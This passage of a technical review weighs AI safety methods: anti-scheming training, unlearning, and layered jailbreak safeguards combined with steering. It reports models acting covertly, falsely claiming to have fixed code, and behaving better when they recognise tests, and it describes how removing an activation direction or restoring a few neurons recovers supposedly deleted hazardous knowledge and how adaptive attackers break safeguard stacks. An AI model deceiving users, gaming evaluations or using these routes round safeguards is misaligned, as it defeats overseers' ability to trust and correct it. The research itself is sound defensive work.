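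Researchers who had not built the training tasks created 26 evaluations spanning more than 180 environments. These measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini. This roughly thirtyfold reduction, in situations unlike the training ones, is among the best average-case results for any method in this field.

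Rare but serious failures remained. Even at a rate of 0.4 per cent, an agent would be expected to act covertly once in 250 such tasks. The improvement was also much smaller in an internal test based on conversations that resemble real use of ChatGPT, where a model might claim to have fixed code when it hadn't. Deception in that test fell from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent. OpenAI warns that the two reductions aren't directly comparable because the tests use different methods, and says it doesn't fully understand why this one was smaller.

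One possible reason is that the models had become better at recognising tests. OpenAI found that this awareness increased after the anti-scheming training and also after ordinary reinforcement learning. To see whether it affected the models' behaviour, the researchers edited their written reasoning. Removing thoughts about being tested made covert actions more common, and inserting such thoughts made covert actions less common.

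In principle, better recognition of tests could greatly reduce the measured rate of covert action by itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model acts covertly in 20 per cent of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of those it does. If it recognises 35 per cent of tests, its measured rate is 13 per cent. If training raises recognition to 98 per cent and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to 0.4 per cent. OpenAI claims only that awareness may explain some of the reduction for o3, and we can't tell how much from the published rates.

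The check on written reasoning also works only if models write down what they are thinking. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) translated the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 into English and found cases where the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. The problem is likely to grow. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Repeating the 2025 experiment on these models would therefore give a less trustworthy answer than it did on o3.

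### Unlearning

Unlearning is the most ambitious of these methods because it is meant to delete dangerous knowledge so that no attack can recover it. Developers usually train the model on text about the hazardous subject, with an objective that makes it worse at that subject, while trying to preserve its other abilities. They then test it on an exam such as WMDP-cyber, which has 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. A score near 25 per cent, the rate for guessing among four answers, looks like success.

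Two studies from 2024 had already given reasons to doubt unlearning. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* found that RMU, a leading method, works mostly by adding "junk" to the residual stream when hazardous topics come up, which makes the model incoherent. Removing the junk restored most of the coherence and a significant part of the knowledge. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost, then tested them on others that couldn't be inferred from the first. Accuracy on the second set returned to 88 per cent of its level before unlearning.

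Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked inside a much wider range of unlearned models as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program. They conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. A Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the main figures. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers, instead of asking for a letter from A to D. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

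The methods hid the knowledge in two main ways. Some in effect installed a backdoor that disrupts the model's internal computation when it reads text about cybersecurity. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary exam worked this way. Others, including gradient ascent and TAR, let the middle layers compute the answer, then suppressed it in layers near the end.

For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, the disruption was largely a shift of the activations in a single direction. Removing that direction raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47 per cent to 72–84 per cent. In these models, unlearning had produced something very like a steering vector, built into the weights and activated by the topic. It failed when that direction was removed, as refusal does when the refusal direction is removed. In several other models, restoring a few dozen of roughly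 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought some of the suppressed answers back to first place.

Training probably hides knowledge instead of deleting it because deletion is harder. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, between 44 and 273 for 15 of the 18 facts they tested. The same neuron can also serve unrelated facts. One contributes the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel. When the objective rewards only a low exam score, training has no reason to untangle these neurons if a simple disruption is enough, just as a few opening words were enough for refusal training.

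Unlearning can still be useful. Nine of the 23 models didn't pass the researchers' test for retained knowledge on most questions, and recognising the right answer is easier than explaining how to carry out an attack. Someone who can only send text to a hosted model also can't remove a direction or restore neurons. The results matter most for open models, where a low exam score gives little assurance because anyone can make these changes.

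### How the methods compare with steering

The entries for steering come from the earlier tests of jailbreak vectors and of the defence JBShield.

| Method | What it edits | Average gain | Result under stronger testing | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering against jailbreaks | activations, while the model runs | known jailbreaks: 100% to between 0 and 14% | 31% success for an adaptive attack on JBShield | up to 16 points on MMLU |
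| Refusal training | weights, with most effect on the opening tokens | harmful answers: 69% to 0% (Llama 2), 85% to 2% (Gemma) | 57% with 40 harmful tokens supplied, 88% after six steps of harmful training | refusals of harmless requests |
| Deeper refusal training | weights, with effect on later tokens too | little left to gain on plain requests | 4.5% with 40 tokens supplied, 18 to 19% for a suffix search | 2 points of win rate |
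| Circuit breakers | weights, to redirect activations on harmful text | high robustness in the original tests | up to 100% | 0.18 points on MT-Bench |
| Training on perturbed activations (Gu and colleagues) | weights, to withstand changed activations | success at the worst layer: 35–60% to 13–30% | weakest layer moves | up to 4 points on mathematics or common sense |
| Anti-scheming training | weights, to reason from a specification | covert actions: 13% to 0.4% (o3) | 14% deception in realistic chats | more recognition of tests |
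| Unlearning | weights, to lower scores on a subject | exam scores near guessing in some models | 14 of 23 models still favour most right answers | incoherence on the subject (RMU) |

The rows can't be ranked against one another because they involve different models, requests and judges, and their percentages measure different things. Attacking a model's opening words, searching for a suffix and inspecting its answer probabilities also require very different levels of access. These results don't show whether steering is stronger or weaker than circuit breakers, for example, because no experiment described here tested each on the same model against the same search with the same budget. In direct comparisons, steering did about as well as a written specification and about as well as inoculation prompting, but neither comparison included an adversarial search against both methods.

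Comparisons within a row are more reliable. We can tell that deeper refusal training helped because the same Llama 2 model faced the same attacks before and after it. The same kind of comparison shows that training on perturbed activations helped, and it also shows the drawbacks of the retrained circuit breakers. The o3 figures also compare one model with itself, but its ability to recognise the tests changed along with its behaviour. The figures for ordinary refusal training are less reliable evidence of its effect, since a chat model differs from its base version in much more than its refusals.

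## Combining partial methods

If every available method leaves some failures, a developer can run several at once. A safeguard stack might screen the user's prompt, steer the model while it answers, and check the reply before releasing it. *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* (Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025) describes this approach as building "a bunch of scalable and hardened things on top of an unsafe model".

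The argument for using several layers is that their failure rates multiply when they fail independently. If an attack gets past each layer 10 per cent of the time, it would then get past two layers 1 per cent of the time and three layers 0.1 per cent of the time.

### When failures multiply

Independence is a strong assumption. For two layers that see the same input and fail at rates p₁ and p₂, the exact chance that both fail is

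p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. With both rates at 10 per cent, the square root is 0.09. If ρ is 0, both layers fail 1 per cent of the time. If ρ is 0.6, they both fail 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4 per cent of the time. The second layer is still useful, but it stops only 36 per cent of the attacks that pass the first, instead of 90 per cent.

Two layers can fail together more often than their overall failure rates suggest, even if they have nothing in common. Suppose a tenth of harmful requests are hard to block, and each layer fails on 80 per cent of those but only about 2 per cent of the rest. Each layer then fails on about 10 per cent of all harmful requests. Even if the two fail independently on any given request, both fail on about 6.4 per cent of requests, rather than 1 per cent, because most of their failures fall on the same hard-to-block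 requests.

Correlation has the opposite effect on harmless requests, which are blocked if any layer refuses them. If two layers each refuse 10 per cent of harmless requests, together they refuse 19 per cent when their errors are independent and 13.6 per cent when the correlation ρ is 0.6. Layers that differ enough to catch harmful requests the others miss therefore also tend to refuse more harmless requests in total.

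Against fixed attacks, combined defences perform fairly close to how they would if their effects were independent. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested combinations of 15 defences, including guard models, which are classifiers that block harmful prompts or replies. The table compares the share of the original attack success that remained under each combination with the share predicted by multiplying the shares for the individual defences. The comparison is rough because the figures are averages over five attacks and two older models.

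| Combination | Left if independent | Left, as measured |
|---|---|---|
| Two guards on the prompt | 14% | 18% |
| Two guards on the reply | 10% | 16% |
| Both pairs together | 3% | 5% |

Their most secure recommended combination adds a change to the prompt and a third guard on the reply. It cut attack success by 97 per cent, but also lowered the helpfulness score by 9 per cent and added about two seconds' delay. On two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it cut attack success by 96 to 100 per cent, but rejected about 8 per cent of harmless requests written to sound dangerous.

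Luo and Han chose the attacks for their success against undefended models, so nobody was looking for prompts that would pass these particular guards. An attacker who does look can sometimes get past the layers one at a time. If one prompt in a thousand passes each of two independent layers, only one in a million passes both. But if the attacker can tell which layer blocked a prompt, and can combine what works against each, the search may take thousands of tries instead of a million. Ian McKenzie and colleagues defeated a safeguard pipeline by breaking its stages in sequence (2026, cited in Alotaibi and Ahmed, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, 2026).

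### Three ways to measure a stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed set out to measure whether safeguards fail together when an attacker adapts to them. They distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- Shared vulnerability: if an attacker targets each safeguard separately, do the same harmful requests get through?
- Shared misses: if every safeguard sees the same prompt, do they miss the same ones?
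- Stack failure: how often does an attacker succeed against the whole assembled stack?

The correlation formula requires the rate of shared misses, meaning how often the same input gets past both layers. This rate can be low even when shared vulnerability is high. For instance, one wording of a request may pass a filter for strange text and another may pass a guard model, while no single wording passes both. Neither quantity determines how often the stack fails, because one layer can change the input to the next.

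The researchers put seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, a 2023 chat model with weak refusal training. They chose a weak model because correlations between failures can't be measured when failures are very rare. For each of 100 harmful requests, a genetic search recombined ready-made sentences placed before the request and kept the versions most likely to make the model start a compliant answer. The search took each safeguard into account, and the researchers ran it three times. In a second attack, a language model read the replies and rewrote its own prompts. This attack evaluated a median of 24 candidates per request, compared with 720 for the genetic search.

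| Safeguard | Attack success, genetic search | Attack success, rewriting model | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Filter for odd tokens | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Probe on an early layer | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Probe on a middle layer | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| System prompt encouraging refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Vote over scrambled copies of the prompt | 65% | 19% | 20% |
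| Guard model, 8 billion parameters | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Against the genetic search, the guard model provided nearly all the protection. Yet it let through 19 per cent of the attacks from the rewriting model, which had a thirtieth of the search budget. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the guard flagged the genetic search's stock sentences as a jailbreak, whereas the rewriting model turned the request into something that looked harmless. They add that 81 per cent of the rewriting model's attacks failed with the guard in place, but 78 per cent failed with no safeguard at all, so the guard contributed very little. The system prompt was useless against the genetic search but by far the best layer against the rewriting model, so a developer who tested with only one of these attacks would have kept the wrong layer for the other.

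The middle-layer probe shows that a good detector can fail completely under attack. On ordinary prompts it had an AUROC of 0.93, the chance of ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, and it blocked 89 of the 100 plain harmful requests. It blocked none of the 300 prompts worded by the genetic search. It also blocked 26 per cent of the benchmark's harmless requests, although the researchers had set its threshold to block 1 per cent of general instructions.

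### The same attack, run twice

Two safeguards can fail on the same requests because some requests are easier to get answered than others, so a correlation between their failures means little without a control. As a control, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the genetic search repeatedly against the model with no safeguards. The average correlation between two runs' successes was 0.62, which can't be due to a weakness shared by safeguards.

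Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard model, the correlations for shared vulnerability ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Five exceeded the control's value of 0.62, by at most 0.026, but the control varied from 0.56 to 0.66, so no pair was distinguishable from it. No pair was distinguishable under the second attack either, where the control was 0.30 and the largest excess over it was 0.03. When a human annotator's labels replaced the automatic grader's where available, no pair was above the control.

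Much of the correlation arises because some requests are easier than others. Controlling for how easily the undefended model answered each request removed 71 per cent of the average correlation between these pairs. The safeguards still aren't independent, and the 6.4 per cent figure is the same whether two layers fail together because they share a design flaw or because some requests are easy. The experiment was also too small to rule out moderate effects of design, since the typical margin of error on a pair's correlation spanned 0.34.

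To measure how often the safeguards missed the same attacks, the researchers ran all seven on the same 800 attack prompts. The misses of the filter for improbable text and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked any prompts and both passed on the model's own answers, so the correlation does not show a serious common weakness. Counting blocked prompts can also overstate how much a safeguard helps. In a repeat of the study on the Llama 2 chat model, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts but barely changed how many attacks succeeded, because almost all of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway.

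### Attacking the assembled stack

Finally, the researchers attacked whole stacks of methods. They compared the results with a prediction in which a request is vulnerable only if the attacker had separately beaten every method in the stack on that request.

| Stack around Vicuna | Predicted | Measured | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
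| Both text filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and system prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Odd-token filter and vote over copies | 59% | 66% | 65% |

Six layers together did better than the best of them alone, but none of the four pairs did better than its stronger member. Every stack where a difference was possible also did worse than predicted. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute this to interactions between the layers, but chance in the attack searches could explain much of it. If two runs against a model with no safeguard each had a success rate of 74 per cent, with a correlation of 0.62, the formula above implies that both would succeed on about 67 per cent of requests. That is roughly the prediction for three of the pairs, whose members blocked almost nothing. The prediction counts a request as protected whenever any one search missed it, so it overstates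 the protection from even a stack that does nothing. The practical advice still holds, because developers can't work out a stack's strength from separate attacks on its parts.

The methods do interact in the false refusals. Of 100 harmless requests, 60 were refused by at least one member tested alone, so without interactions the stack would have refused 60. It refused 83, including 23 that no member had refused by itself. Search luck can't explain the difference, because nobody optimised the harmless requests and the figure was the same in all three runs. The system prompt and the vote over scrambled copies both alter how the model answers, and together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. The full stack also refused 398 of a second set of 400 harmless requests, chosen to test over-refusal.

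On Llama 2, which is much harder to jailbreak, the stack without the guard failed on 6.3 per cent of requests. The predicted rate was 1.3 per cent, and the best single method in the stack failed on 5.3 per cent. The full stack had no failures in 300 attempts, but it also refused every harmless request in both sets. The model alone already refused half of the first set and 88 per cent of the second. Both models are old and small, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems.

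### Ten attempts instead of one

The second study of layers, *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026), protected somewhat newer models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, with a stack that needed less compute. The stack marks the user's message as data, adds a reminder of the model's safety obligations, and then has the same model reread its reply in a fresh context without the attacker's text. If the model finds the reply harmful, the stack replaces it with a refusal.

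They first ran 300 fixed harmful prompts. Then they gave another language model up to ten attempts at each of the same 300 harmful aims, letting it revise its prompt after each reply. The table gives attack success rates.

| Defence | Qwen, fixed prompts | Qwen, adaptive | Llama, fixed prompts | Llama, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
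| Marking the message as data | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered defence | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Qwen, the layers prevented 71 per cent of the successes in the fixed test but only 39 per cent of those in the adaptive one. They still helped in the adaptive test, where the reduction in percentage points was slightly larger (29 against 24). But a developer who had seen only the fixed test would expect one harmful request in ten to succeed, when a patient attacker succeeds on nearly half. On Llama, the reminder and the marking performed equally well in the fixed test, but there was a large difference between them once the attacker could retry.

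Most of the rise came from the number of attempts. When the researchers hid the replies from the attacker and told it only that each attempt had failed, it succeeded on 41 of 100 requests against the layered Qwen, compared with 48 when it could read them. Against the undefended model, it succeeded on 70 without the replies and 72 with them. If each attempt had an independent 9.7 per cent chance of success on every request, ten attempts would succeed on 64 per cent of requests. The actual figure was 45 per cent, which suggests that some requests are much harder than others, as in the studies of repeated sampling.

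The output check provided most of the gain from layering. On Qwen's fixed prompts, the attack success rate was 20.3 per cent with marking alone, 18.3 with the reminder added, and 9.7 with the output check added as well. Bayoumi and colleagues argue that input defences share a weakness because each relies on the model obeying an instruction about how to treat the prompt. They point out that 73 per cent of the requests that beat the marking under adaptive attack also beat the reminder. But the attacker beat the reminder on 60 per cent of all requests, so we would expect a 60 per cent overlap even if the two defences failed independently. The implied correlation is about 0.3. When the researchers repeated their attack on the undefended model, about a quarter of the outcomes changed, which implies a correlation of about 0.4 between two runs with no defence. By the standard of Alotaibi and Ahmed's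 control, the overlap is no evidence of a shared weakness. The small gain from adding the reminder to the marking is better evidence of one.

The layers raised the refusal rate for harmless but dangerous-sounding requests from 9.6 to 19.6 per cent on Qwen and from 8.0 to 25.6 per cent on Llama. The output check caused only 16 of the 49 wrongful refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama. Using the check alone might therefore keep much of the protection with fewer wrongful refusals, but the researchers didn't test that. The check also depends on how well the model detects harm in its own output, which may be why the stack held up so much better on Llama than on Qwen.

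### Measured pairings with steering

Neither of these stacks included steering. The pairing researchers have tested most is steering with safety training, if only because they usually steer chat models that have already learned to refuse. For example, the vectors that undid known jailbreaks were applied to models with refusal training.

How well steering combines with training may depend on the kind of training. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models of 8 to 9 billion parameters in three ways: on example answers, on answers with reasoning that justifies the safety decision, and on pairs of better and worse answers. Training on pairs gave the lowest attack success on a set of jailbreaks, 3 per cent for Gemma 2 against 39 to 44 per cent with the other methods. But the refusal directions differed between training methods, and no method met all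 three of the researchers' goals, which were to spread refusal over many components, preserve ability, and keep behaviour correctable by small edits. A developer who switches to a safer training method may therefore find the model harder to steer.

Steering can also make up for training that goes wrong. Herbster and colleagues took the Llama model they had fine-tuned on risky financial advice and steered it with vectors made before that fine-tuning. Its honesty score rose from 46 to 79 per cent with the target rule and to 75 per cent with the mirror rule. The vectors therefore served as a second layer of protection after fine-tuning had damaged the first.

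Steering and prompting don't always add up. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, had an 8-billion-parameter Llama write Python code for tasks that invite five kinds of security flaw. They steered it with two vectors at once, one for safe code and one for correct code, and separately tried a prompt listing the pitfalls to avoid. Their score multiplies the share of correct programs by the share without the flaw. For one flaw, loading stored data without checking it, the scores were:

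| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20.8 |
| Prompt | 13.8 |
| Steering | 94.1 |
| Both | 52.6 |

The combination was far better than the prompt and far worse than steering alone. Across the five flaws, it beat the prompt on three but beat steering on only two, the ones where steering alone worked least well. Yan and Yao call the methods complementary, partly because the prompt shifts the activations almost at right angles to the safety vector. These scores suggest that the angle is a poor guide to whether two methods help each other. However, the comparison favours steering alone, because the researchers chose its settings on the test tasks and then reused them with the prompt. The experiment also had no attacker, so it measures only average behaviour.

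Most designs that combine steering with a classifier are gated, meaning that the classifier decides when to steer. CAST, a baseline in *AlphaSteer*, works this way. *SafeSteer* (2025) describes a defence for models that read images as well as text. Adding a classifier restored the model's usefulness and kept the defence strong, because a safety prefix was no longer added to every request.

That is a real benefit, but gating doesn't give the protection of two layers. Suppose a classifier misses 10 per cent of attacks, steering fails on 10 per cent of those it catches, and every attack works on the unsteered model. The gated system then fails on 19 per cent of attacks. If the classifier and steering vector instead acted independently on every request, both would fail on only 1 per cent. Bayoumi and colleagues abandoned a gate for this reason. Their first design applied its defences only to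 prompts flagged by a classifier, which cleared 116 of 300 harmful prompts. Those 116 accounted for 73 per cent of the successful attacks.

Steering at two stages has also brought little improvement. The defence in *CounterSteer* edits activations while the model reads a tool's output. Its main weakness is injections that alter a detail of a legitimate action. When the model was also steered while writing its answer, the search for such injections still succeeded in 11 of 18 cases, down from 13.

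### Recommended but untested pairings

*CounterSteer* recommends addressing that weakness with provenance control, a rule outside the model that accepts a value, such as a bank account number, only if it comes from the user or a source the user named. This is sensible because the rule doesn't depend on how the model reads the text, so wording that defeats the steering has no obvious advantage against the rule. But the paper doesn't test steering and provenance control together.

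It does compare steering with SecAlign, which fine-tunes a model to ignore injected instructions, and the results suggest what combining them might achieve. Under the same search, SecAlign failed in only 1 of the 18 cases, although its training had included similar wordings. That suggests it could cover steering's main weakness. In a broader set of 180 attacks, 12 succeeded against steering and 9 against SecAlign, all on tasks where the user had told the agent to follow instructions in a document. Combining the two methods would probably help little on those tasks, because both already fail there.

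*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) proposes combining steering with a probe that reads the first few tokens of the reply and can stop it. The probe is meant to catch attacks that never trigger the gate on the steering. The idea is reasonable, but in November 2026 Mitra reported errors in his evaluation code and said that the paper's empirical results are not supported.

Any such pairing needs testing as a whole, because a steering vector can weaken the refusals that the other method relies on, as the compliance and JSON vectors did.

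### Classifiers and probes in production

Companies already run classifiers and probes around their models. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The company's researchers put these through thousands of hours of red teaming (deliberate attempts to break a system) against universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on many requests. The review also lists work on rapid response, which uses a few examples of a new jailbreak to block similar ones. In his review of earlier research, Mitra notes a report of safety probes deployed on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

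Outsiders find it hard to tell how much each layer contributes. In pilot runs, Luo and Han found that published attacks had almost no success against the leading commercial models. They attribute this to the providers' internal safety mechanisms, and left these models out of the study because an added defence had nothing to improve. The result is encouraging, but the attacks were written without knowledge of those defences, and the pilot runs can't separate the effect of classifiers from that of better safety training.

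Providers can also act on a user's history, which a filter that checks one prompt at a time cannot do. Luo and Han cite Anthropic's policy of applying stronger filters to accounts that repeatedly break its rules. In Bayoumi and colleagues' tests, the attacker's first attempt succeeded only about as often as a fixed prompt. Detecting and limiting repeated attempts could therefore help as much as adding another filter, provided that an attacker can't open a new account.
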